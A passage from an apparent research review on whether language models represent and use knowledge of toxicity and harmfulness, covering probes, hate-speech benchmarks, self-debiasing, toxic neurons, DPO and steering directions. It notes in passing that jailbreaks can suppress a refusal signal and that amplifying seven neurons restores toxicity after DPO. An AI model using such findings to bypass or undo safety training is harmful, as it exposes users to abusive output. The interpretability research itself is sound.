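Probes trained on another harmful collection, ForbiddenQuestions, did even worse on harmful requests. The one for Gemma-3-27B caught none of those in HarmBench. Wang, Wei and colleagues describe the overall fall in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but it was 4 to 21 points on Dolly and 56 to 99 points on the harmful requests.

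The probes did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned a cue that led them to wrong answers. That cue was probably the form of the requests. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mainly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe that had learned to treat instructions as harmless would fail in this way.

Further experiments support this explanation. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, usually above 95%. The collections are therefore easy to separate by wording, though this doesn't show that the probes separate them that way. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful requests while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests classified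 only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the edited requests without changing their harmless meaning, accuracy rose again, from 20.6% to 96.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench.

Individual words also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. Changing the setup didn't help much. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all failed on new data, as did probes on base models. On the edited requests, logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the original type of classifier.

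The edited requests are the weakest part of this evidence. GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that looked or sounded like the dangerous ones, and was given the example of turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". The results can look like clumsy attempts to disguise a harmful request, and a careful human reader might also be suspicious of them. The failures on HarmBench and AdvBench don't have this problem.

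Wang, Wei and colleagues don't conclude that the models themselves lack knowledge of harmfulness. When they asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the answers were 96.5% to 100% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. This is good evidence against treating the probes' failure as proof that the models lack this knowledge. But these were the original requests, which are easy to separate, so the result doesn't show how accurate the models would be on requests with misleading wording.

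The study applies only partly to toxic text. Online comments don't open with stock phrases such as "How to make a", although each forum has a style that a probe could learn. The findings on trigger words are more directly relevant, because even prompted models react to such words. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o flagged 49% of harmless news comments that contained an offensive term and 6% of those that didn't. But many of its false positives were comments without such a term, so trigger words can't fully explain them. The topic had a slight effect too. Introducing a harmless comment as part of a discussion about politics, rather than with a neutral introduction, raised the false positive rate by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

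### Can broader training data repair the probes?

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and if wording is enough, it need not use anything else. Its failure on new data may therefore reflect its training data and not a lack of knowledge in the model. Schwarz (2026) tested this in *The Entanglement Wall* with 450 pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. A pair might consist of a request for help spreading a piece of malware and a request for help analysing it.

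Schwarz first trained probes for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca. Their AUC was at least 0.996 on a broad test set but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. The probes still scored the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of the pairs, so they had learned more than the topic. But with the cut-offs from the original data, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests while also blocking 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones, including 69 of 70 for Llama.

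When Schwarz trained probes on the pairs themselves, they recovered the distinction in all three models he tried. The information was evidently in the models' vectors, but the first probes had not learned to use it. Classifiers that saw only the text also got worse when moved from the broad data to the pairs, so reading a model's internal states does not cause the problem.

Careful training data reduced probes' reliance on wording but did not remove it. On XSTest, Schwarz's probes rarely flagged safe prompts, whereas those in *False Sense of Security* flagged around half. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes probes trained on XSTest's similarly worded safe and unsafe prompts. On new prompts from other sources, these probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.03 to 0.20 in AUC, but flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that only sounded harmful.

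David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used much broader data, combining 13 collections of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary chat. They tested probes on each collection after training them on the others. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC on HarmBench was 0.81. For the same model and test set, the probes in *False Sense of Security* caught at most 29% of harmful requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but the probe clearly still worked on a collection it hadn't been trained on.

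Asking the model to classify each request before the probe read the model's vectors raised that AUC to 0.91. Averaged over the test collections, the gain was about 4 points for Llama, 3 for Gemma and less than 1 for Qwen. Surprisingly, asking the model to sort requests under the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as using "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect true harmfulness, and this result is a good reason for caution.

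*HatePrototypes* (Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin, 2025) evaluated the vectors of small hate-speech models separately from their classifiers. BERT, trained on the mostly explicit hate in HateXplain, did poorly on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which contains more implied stereotypes. The researchers then discarded BERT's final classifier and averaged the vectors of 500 hateful texts and, separately, 500 harmless texts from the second dataset. They labelled each new text by whichever average its vector was closer to, which raised macro-F1 by 28 points, to 71%. This suggests that the vectors contained much of the relevant information but the original classifier's boundary was in the wrong place. However, BERT had already been trained on thousands of hateful posts, so the result is weak evidence about what a general-purpose model knows.

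### Hostility without slurs

If models relied only on bad words, they should miss hostility that contains none. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, tested this with 4,745 hateful posts about 28 groups. From each post, they extracted a hostile conclusion, such as that a group should be expelled. A language model then wrote two calmer statements that would lead a reader to that conclusion, such as "Groups that increase crime harm the community" and a claim that the group has increased crime in the town. A second version replaced the group's name with a coded reference, and a third turned the argument into a natural-sounding post with disclaimers and insinuation. The table gives the percentage of texts that each system flagged as hateful.

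| System | Original post | Calm argument | Coded group | Insinuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.5 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| HateBERT (IMSyPP) | 77.9 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 17.0 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Average of 12 systems | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

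This is the sceptics' best evidence on toxic language itself. The small trained detectors did worst as a group, which fits the idea that they depend on explicit wording. But the best general-purpose models still flagged most of the calm arguments, so they must rely on more than slurs.

The models' failure is also smaller than the fall suggests. Three trained annotators checked a sample, and the majority found a hostile viewpoint in 85% of the calm arguments, 76% of the texts with coded groups and 64% of the insinuating posts, the hardest texts. A judge that always agreed with the majority would therefore have flagged only 64% of the insinuating posts, while GPT5-mini flagged about 50%. The benchmark also contains no harmless texts, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%.

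Su and colleagues then tested whether the models couldn't recognize hostility or hadn't worked out what the text implied. They added the text's unstated premise to the prompt, such as that the group harms the community. Qwen3-4B's detection rate on the insinuating posts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that models mostly fail because they miss a reasoning step. That may be right, but the added premise is itself openly hostile, and the model could have flagged the premise rather than the post. Adding the same premise to harmless posts would have shown how much of the increase came from the premise alone.

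A second study supports the sceptics' case by showing the same model making the opposite mistake. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label machine-written texts about 34 identity groups. It did well overall, with an F1 of 86.5% against human labels, but it called 748 harmless texts hateful and missed only 270 hateful ones. Many texts in this kind of collection contain profanity without being hateful. A judge that gave too much weight to wording would make both mistakes, flagging crude but harmless text and missing polite hostility. But sensitivity to bad words alone wouldn't explain why GPT-5-mini's F1 was 75% for texts about Asian people and 96% for texts about Christians.

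Some kinds of implicit hate are hard to detect even for models trained on hate speech. Proskurina and colleagues divided implicit hate into types and found that incitement was the hardest to classify. Models trained on other datasets classified only 40% to 58% of it correctly. Some of these models consistently missed "White Alabama is counting on you", a call to action in which every word is neutral or positive.

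### Inconsistent explanations

Sceptics also point to the reasons models give for their verdicts. If a model understood why a text was toxic, its reasons should stay consistent under further questioning. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* tests this on five datasets with Ministral-8B and Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The researchers first asked each model whether a text was toxic and why. They then showed the model its own reasons and asked whether it needed more, from the text or from outside knowledge. Finally, they tested each reason separately. If the model had called the text toxic, they expected it to accept each reason as sufficient, since a single violation makes a text toxic. If it had called the text non-toxic, they expected every reason to be necessary, so the model should ask for more when one was missing.

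These questions have no labelled answers, so the scores are based on the model's confidence in its own words:

C = e^(−U), where U = r₁(−ln p₁) + r₂(−ln p₂) + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence. The weights r₁, r₂ and so on add up to 1 and are larger for tokens that matter more to its meaning. The sufficiency score for one reason is then

sufficiency = w × C × (1 − I).

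The value of w is 1 if the model answers that the reason is sufficient, 0.5 if its answer is doubtful and 0.1 if its answer is no. The value of I is higher when the model then gives further reasons that are confident and new. The table gives average scores over the five datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Support measures how confident and relevant the original reasons were.

| Model | Support | Sufficiency | Necessity |
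|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Llama-8B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Llama-70B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The models gave plausible reasons, but their answers about those reasons weren't what the researchers expected. Llama-8B labeled its full list of reasons sufficient for about 40% to 60% of texts, yet it added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral-8B labeled its list sufficient only three times in the whole study. Llama-3B and Ministral-8B often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

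The low scores for individual reasons are weaker evidence against understanding than they appear. A model that judges a reason insufficient can score at most 0.1, but that judgement may be correct. "The text contains profanity" is a natural reason to list, yet many people would say that profanity alone doesn't make a text toxic. Llama-8B lost much of its score by adding extra reasons, which may reflect a chatbot's tendency to elaborate. Ministral-8B's relatively high necessity score is also weak evidence of understanding, because it nearly always answered that more reasons were needed, whatever its verdict. The researchers acknowledge that they had no human judgements to check their scores against.

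Poor explanations also don't show that the verdicts are wrong, since people can recognize an insult without being able to say which of its features are necessary or sufficient. The contradictions were most obvious in the smaller models. Llama-70B was consistent about its full list of reasons for more than 90% of texts. It did badly mainly on the questions about individual reasons, where the expected answers are debatable.

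## Whether the model uses this knowledge when it writes

A model that recognizes insults might still write them, because the most accurate continuation of an abusive web page is often more abuse. When researchers make a model use its knowledge of toxicity before it chooses each word, its text clearly becomes less toxic. They have also altered signals inside the model to see whether its text changes, and those results seem to conflict. Subtracting a toxicity direction makes the text less toxic, but deleting the features behind a toxicity probe can leave the next word unchanged.

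### Self-debiasing

Schick and colleagues designed self-debiasing so that a model could apply the knowledge it had shown in self-diagnosis to its own writing. At each step, the model calculates the probabilities of the next word twice. The first time, it reads only the text so far, x. The second time, x follows an introduction such as "The following text contains a threat:", which encourages the model to write one. Words that become more probable after the introduction are suspect. For each word w,

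Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | introduction, x)

new p(w) ∝ α(w) × p(w | x),

where α(w) is 1 if Δ(w) is zero or more, and e^(λΔ(w)) if it is negative. The new probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a swear word has a probability of 0.10 after the text alone and 0.14 after the introduction, so Δ is −0.04. Before rescaling, the word keeps 67% of its probability with λ = 10 and about 2% with λ = 100. Words that the introduction doesn't make more likely keep the same probabilities relative to one another. To avoid several attributes at once, the method uses a separate introduction for each attribute and the lowest Δ for each word.

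Schick and colleagues tested this on GPT2-XL with 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to provoke very toxic text. The table gives the percentage of continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher, for toxicity alone and averaged over six attributes. It also gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Version of GPT2-XL | Toxicity | Average of six attributes | Perplexity |
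|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.1 | 39.4 | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7 | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5 | 17.6 | 21.4 |
| List of 403 banned words | 44.5 | 27.2 | – |
| Further training on clean text | 51.5 | 32.8 | 18.8 |

At its strongest setting, the method cut the average from 39.4% to 17.6%. Perplexity rose, but crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 prompts rated the self-debiased text slightly more fluent. They also found the attributes in it about half as often (12.7% instead of 25.2%).

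Self-debiasing also caught toxic text that contained none of the words on the banned-word list. When Schick and colleagues combined the list with the mildest version of self-debiasing, the average fell from 27.2% to 22.2%. Full descriptions of the attributes also worked better than single keywords such as "rude" and "racist", which suggests that the model used the meaning of the description.

The method sometimes fails. One prompt, from a police report, broke off in the middle of a death threat, and with λ = 10, GPT2-XL completed the threat exactly as it had without the method. The method also assesses each word before the rest of the text is generated, so it can penalize a word that would have turned out to be harmless.

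Self-debiasing does not change GPT2-XL's weights, so the model already had the knowledge but did not use it to avoid toxicity in ordinary text generation. Self-debiasing works only because the introduction makes toxic words more probable, which means that the model connects a description of toxicity with the words it writes. A base model does use that connection, but to match its context, whether the context is abusive or polite.

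### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2

Finding the machinery behind toxic output requires a closer look at the feed-forward layers. Each consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron has two fixed vectors. The key vector k determines how strongly the neuron responds to the current residual-stream vector x. The value vector v is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it responds:

feed-forward output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x).

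The number mᵢ is the neuron's activation. In GPT-2, the function g leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. Multiplying a value vector by the model's vocabulary matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more probable when its activation is positive.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues used a probe to find neurons that promote toxic text in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly from the last layer's vectors, averaged over each comment. They then chose the 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. One in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Others promote contemptuous words that a profanity filter would not block. One of these promotes "delusional", "hypocritical"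 and "arrogant", and another promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

To test whether these directions affect what GPT-2 writes, Lee and colleagues subtracted them from the last layer's vector at every step of generation:

new x = x − αW,

where W is the chosen direction and α its strength. They used 1,199 prompts that provoke very toxic text, and scored the continuations with Perspective. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting the single value vector from layer 19 lowered it to 0.305. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24, so the text remained reasonably fluent.

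This is good evidence that the direction can control toxic output, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 uses a judgement about toxicity when it writes. The last layer's vector feeds almost directly into the logits. Subtracting αW from it therefore lowers a token's logit by roughly α times the inner product of W and that token's vector, and the tokens with the largest inner products are swear words. The intervention resembles a banned-word list, except that it makes words less likely instead of banning them, and it affects more words.

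In one example, GPT-2 completed "You are such a piece of" with a swear word. With the layer 19 value vector subtracted, it wrote "work" instead. This removed the swear word, but "You are such a piece of work" is still an insult. GPT-2 did, however, continue the text as if it were describing a project. The comparison also lacks a control that subtracts a random vector of the same size.

### What DPO changes

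Developers usually reduce toxicity by further training, not by subtracting vectors. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, it minimizes

loss = ln(1 + (N/P)^β).

P is the probability of the preferred continuation under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original model. N is the same ratio for the rejected continuation, and β is a constant. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as P rises relative to N.

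Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way, using pairs made from Wikipedia prompts. Its average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its weights hardly changed. Every weight vector, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means an identical direction.

After DPO, the toxic neurons activated less strongly because the residual stream reaching them had shifted slightly, in a direction that matched their key vectors less well. The shift came from tiny changes to the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons have small negative activations on any given text. Their value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, and multiplying the changes by negative activations reversed them, so together they pushed the residual stream away from the toxic neurons.

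If this explanation is right, making the toxic neurons more sensitive should undo the training. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, and average toxicity returned to 0.458 with no increase in perplexity. DPO had left the ability to write toxic text in place and made it harder to trigger. These results call for some caution because Lee and colleagues had used the toxicity probe to generate the rejected continuations, so training against them would steer GPT-2 away from whatever the probe detects.

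### Four groups of neurons

The toxic neurons account for a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger base models. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one model or run into another, to set only the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. They measured how far toxicity fell, then did the same for much larger groups of neurons. The table gives average toxicity scores from Detoxify, an automatic classifier.

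| Model | Unchanged | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Probe direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.350 |

The 256 toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Lee and colleagues' explanation was incomplete even for GPT-2, and it accounts for very little of the effect in the newer models Llama and Gemma.

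The rest of the effect comes from small changes across the whole network. A neuron's contribution to the toxicity direction is its activation multiplied by its value vector's alignment with that direction. DPO can therefore reduce toxicity by lowering the activation of neurons that point towards it or raising the activation of neurons that point away from it. Both kinds include neurons with positive and negative activations, so there are four groups. For example, a neuron with an alignment of −0.5 and an activation of −0.2 adds 0.1 to the toxicity direction, and raising its activation to −0.1 halves that contribution.

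Only 52% to 58% of neurons changed in a way that reduced toxicity, and the rest increased it. Yang and colleagues drew the four groups from the neurons that reduced it, about 240,000 in Llama. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma. Patching had an advantage over DPO because it left out the neurons that increased toxicity, so the comparison mainly confirms that many small contributions add up.

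Yang and colleagues then reproduced DPO's effect without training. They selected the 55% of neurons in each group most closely aligned with the probe, in either direction, and changed their activations by 1%. Toxicity fell at least as much as with DPO in all four models, though the models became somewhat worse at reproducing Wikipedia text.

They also tried a cruder toxicity direction, the average vector of five swear words minus the average vector of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". With this direction and 60% of the neurons, toxicity fell to between 0.162 and 0.258, close to the results of DPO. A direction made from ten words reduced toxicity nearly as much as one a probe had learned from hundreds of thousands of comments. These interventions may therefore work largely by changing the choice between coarse and friendly words. They might have little effect on a politely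 worded stereotype, which the prompts and the scoring were not designed to test.

Toxic output depends on attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, as well as on feed-forward neurons. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that are both necessary and sufficient for toxic text. Intervening on these heads reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than other methods on datasets that include implicit hate. The best place to intervene varies between models. According to *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), subtracting a toxic direction at the input to attention worked best in GPT-2 but had almost no effect in an 8-billion-parameter model, where the feed-forward outputs were the best target.

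### Tracing the probe and the next word separately

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) started from the toxicity probe's score rather than the model's output, and asked which computations inside the model make that score high. Their method, concept-targeted attribution, replaces each feed-forward layer with an approximation built from sparse features. It then traces how much each feature contributes to a chosen number, normally the logit of the next token. They used both that logit and the probe's score, and compared the features that mattered for each.

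Their probe's direction was the difference between the average last-token vectors of the toxic and cleaned-up sentences in ParaDetox. In Gemma-2-2B, they used layer 22 of 26, where the probe was 90% accurate. For each of 50 prompts, they removed the features that mattered only for the probe, those that mattered only for the next token, or those that mattered for both. The table shows the average probe score and how often the most likely next token changed.

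| Features removed | Approximate number | Probe score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 102.5 | 0% |
| Probe only | 190 | 41.3 | 0% |
| Output only | 347 | 101.8 | 100% |
| Shared | 166 | 36.5 | 38% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely separate features to represent toxicity and to choose its next token. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, except that removing the shared features changed 78% of the tokens and slightly raised the probe's score. The role of the shared features is therefore less consistent across models than the roles of the other two sets.

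The split between 0% and 100% is so clean partly because of how Palit and colleagues chose the features. For each prompt, they kept the features that together explained 80% of the effect on the chosen number. The probe-only features were, by definition, not among those kept for the next token, so removing them was unlikely to change it. The output-only features were selected because they supported that token. The probe-only result is still informative, since removing 190 features at once could have had unexpected effects, but the two percentages exaggerate how separate the two processes are.

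The test of the output was also narrow, because a model can become less likely to write an insult without changing its most probable next token. Suppose each token has a 10% chance of being a swear word, and removing some features cuts this to 5%. The most probable token might never change, but the chance of at least one swear word in 20 sampled tokens would fall from 88% to 64%. For many toxic sentences, the most probable next token is also something like a full stop or a line break, just as it would be after a polite sentence.

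Palit and colleagues also found that the probe relies mostly on two features in the first layer, each present in about half of the toxic prompts. One responds to derogatory words about intelligence and sanity, and the other to strong swear words and slurs. Their presence alone predicts the probe's score fairly well, even in the last layers. A few later features respond to context, but this probe mainly detects bad words.

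This supports the sceptics' account of probes, though the training data makes it less surprising. Palit and colleagues chose ParaDetox because both sentences in a pair have the same topic, so the probe can't rely on topic words. But when the clean version replaces only the rude word, as in the ham sandwich example, that word is the main thing left to learn. A probe trained on polite hostility and harmless profanity might depend on quite different features.

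### Why steering works when deletion does not

Subtracting a probe's direction made GPT-2 and three newer models less toxic, but deleting the features a probe relied on did not change Gemma's next token. These results are compatible because the two interventions change the model's internal vector in different ways.

Suppose, in a simplified model, that the vector contains just two numbers, a and b. The probe's score is a, and the logit of a swear word is a − b. Deleting a feature that had added 1 to both numbers lowers the score by 1 but leaves the logit unchanged. Subtracting 1 along the probe's direction lowers only a, so the score and the logit both fall by 1. In a real model, deleting features changes thousands of numbers besides the probe's score, and Palit and colleagues' selection favoured features with little overall effect on the top token.

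Steering can also change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that this can happen when a direction combines a part that carries information but doesn't affect the output with a dormant part that could affect the output but normally stays constant. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) retells a simple example with three numbers. The network copies its input into the first and third numbers, and its output is the third plus twice the second. If the input rises by 1, the three numbers change by (1, 0, 1) and the output rises by 1.

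Suppose a researcher copies only the part of this change that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). The state changes by (½, ½, 0), and the output again rises by 1. The whole effect comes through the second number, which the network never changes by itself, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network uses this direction. In a test on a real model, replacing such a direction in one feed-forward layer reduced a difference between two logits by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's entire output changed it by only 8%.

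There is also a statistical reason why the best direction for detecting a property may be a poor one for controlling it. A good detector gives little weight to numbers that vary a lot among texts of the same kind. Suppose toxic and harmless texts differ on average by 2 on one number, which has a variance of 16 within each group, and by 1 on another, which has a variance of 1. If the numbers vary independently, the best linear detector divides each difference by its variance, giving weights of 0.125 and 1, so it relies mostly on the second number. But moving a typical harmless text to where toxic texts lie requires changing the first number by twice as much as the second.

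Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions ranging from the best detector to the plain difference between averages. They used three instruction-tuned models and matched the directions for how much they disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference between averages than the direction that detected best was. The properties were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result may not hold for toxicity. It also can't explain Palit and colleagues' finding, because their probe already used the difference between averages. Adding or subtracting that direction might well change Gemma's output.

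For other properties, a direction that detects the property does not always control it. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares directions that detect whether a text involves a particular value with directions that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct emphasize that value. The two kinds were no more alike than random directions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in Gemma 2-2B that perfectly separated questions about real places and people from questions about invented ones. Adding it to the model's vectors made the model invent more answers. For a choice between two output formats, however, one direction both detected the format and changed it in every test.

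The format direction was the difference between the vocabulary vectors of the two competing tokens, so it acted directly on the choice between them. In the last layer, a toxicity probe's direction lies close to the vocabulary vectors of swear words, so it also acts directly on the choice of token. This may explain why toxicity has been fairly easy to steer.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The best evidence that a model's internal assessment affects its behaviour concerns harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues derived one direction from the harmfulness signal they found at the end of the instruction, and another from the refusal signal at the end of the whole prompt. The directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one makes the model refuse harmless instructions.

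Refusals alone therefore couldn't show that the directions have different roles. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a user's request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Models answer "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

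The cake test is ambiguous by itself because "No" is the correct answer but also a word that the refusal direction might promote. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" isn't the same as refusing to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may act in a shallow way, by eliciting words associated with refusal. The test with a request to make a bomb is less ambiguous. The model answers "Certainly" in that test, and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the direction had made the request seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

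In these models, an internal signal of harmfulness affects both the answer to a question about harm and the decision to refuse. The signal doesn't guarantee a refusal, because some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so the model complies with a request that it still represents as harmful. The connection also seems to become stronger with training. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, harmfulness directions from after pretraining steered the finished chatbot much more than those from late in pretraining, which had only a modest effect.

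Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests, not toxic wording, but a model may similarly represent a text as abusive and still write more of it. If so, a model's rude output would be weak evidence about how well it can judge other people's comments. That possibility is another reason to doubt LATTE's rule that a model must be free of a leaning before it can detect that leaning.

### An experiment that could settle the question

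A decisive test would apply steering and deletion to the same model and the same texts, chosen so that using knowledge of toxicity leads to a clean continuation. Palit and colleagues mention a suitable case, a harassment report that quotes an abusive message and continues with "The platform…". A model that has detected the abuse might predict "removed" as the next word, which would be much less likely if the quoted message were an invitation to lunch.

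The experiment would use many pairs of reports that differ only in the quoted message. For each pair, researchers would copy the toxicity signal from the report with the harmless message into the model's vectors for the report with the toxic one. If the model uses the signal, "removed" should become less probable, even though the word has nothing to do with swearing. Because the copied signal comes from a real text, it stays within its normal range, which makes a dormant route less likely to explain the result.

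Some of the quoted messages should be hostile but polite, and others crude but friendly. A model that responds to toxicity should predict removal for the hostile messages but not the friendly ones, and the transferred signal should change its predictions accordingly. If a direction made from ten words, like Yang and colleagues', had the same effect as the probe's direction, the model would probably be relying on vocabulary.

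Researchers would also need to compare each effect with the effects of random interventions. For steering, Galeone and colleagues used 100 random directions of equal size and ten based on irrelevant word pairs. For deletion, the equivalent is to remove the same number of randomly chosen features that are active in the text. As a further check, researchers could swap the model's whole internal vector at the same point. If the toxicity signal alone has a larger effect than the whole vector, it may be working through a dormant route. The larger effect would not prove this, because *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that even a direction validated as genuine had a larger effect than the whole vector.

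In a second part of the experiment, the model would write freely. The probe should be trained on vectors recorded during writing, as in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, because the toxicity signal may differ between text the model reads and text it produces. Researchers would sample many full continuations with the signal intact, deleted and reversed, and have people rate them for hostility as well as profanity. If deleting the signal lowered the probe's score but changed neither the ratings nor the probability of "removed", the model would have information about toxicity that it doesn't use. If the ratings and the probability both changed, and the random interventions had little effect, that would be strong evidence that the model uses what it knows.

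## Whether the knowledge comes from pretraining or from later training

A model can learn about toxic language in pretraining, from text that contains insults and threats along with people's reactions to them. It can also learn later, when developers train it on selected examples and ratings, some of which show it what to avoid. Researchers sometimes call a model's knowledge of toxicity "intrinsic", which suggests that it came from pretraining alone. If it did, base models should already have it. If it came from safety training, a model used to judge toxicity would mostly be applying its developer's policy.

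Base models clearly have some knowledge of toxicity, since the larger ones that Schick and colleagues tested could diagnose it without any safety training. Experiments that change the pretraining text also suggest that pretraining is a major source of this knowledge. The contribution of later training is less clear, because the main comparison of base and instruction-tuned judges does not separate recognizing toxicity from answering a question properly.

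### Pretraining on 4chan

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tests whether a model that reads more toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity. The idea behind the experiment is that features compete for space. A vector of M numbers has room for only M directions at right angles to one another, so a model with more features than that must let some overlap. The entanglement of feature i is its largest overlap with any other feature:

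Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Three directions spread evenly over a plane all have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them lie 20 degrees apart and the third is at right angles to the line midway between them, the close pair have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has only 0.17. Low entanglement makes a feature easier to detect, and easier to change without disturbing others.

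The researchers first trained a tiny transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream. Its training data came from three generators, each producing four distinct sequences, and the researchers counted each sequence as a feature. With 12 features in four dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be below √(8/44), or about 0.43, and typical values were around 0.8. When one generator supplied little of the data, its features were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell sharply as its share grew. The researchers suggest that toxicity is a similarly rare feature in cleaned web text. The sequences had no meaning, so the experiment illustrates the hypothesis but provides little evidence about toxicity itself.

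They then pretrained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same clean web text from a collection called C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%, which raised the total from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

After seeing four worked examples, the models answered yes or no when asked whether texts from ToxiGen were toxic. Their detection improved consistently as the share of 4chan text in pretraining grew. Better general ability probably doesn't explain this, because with the total amount of text held equal, scores on a 57-subject exam barely changed, from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% at a share of 20%. None of these models had received safety training, so the improvement came from the pretraining text.

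The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head and compared the versions with 0% and 25% 4chan text. Adding the 4chan text improved the average probe's accuracy by only about one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18. The paper gives no unit, but these must be percentage points, since accuracies written as fractions can't differ by more than 1. The interval doesn't fit the reported p-value of 0.0002. An interval that narrow and that far from zero would normally go with a p-value far below one in a million, so the two figures probably come from different calculations.

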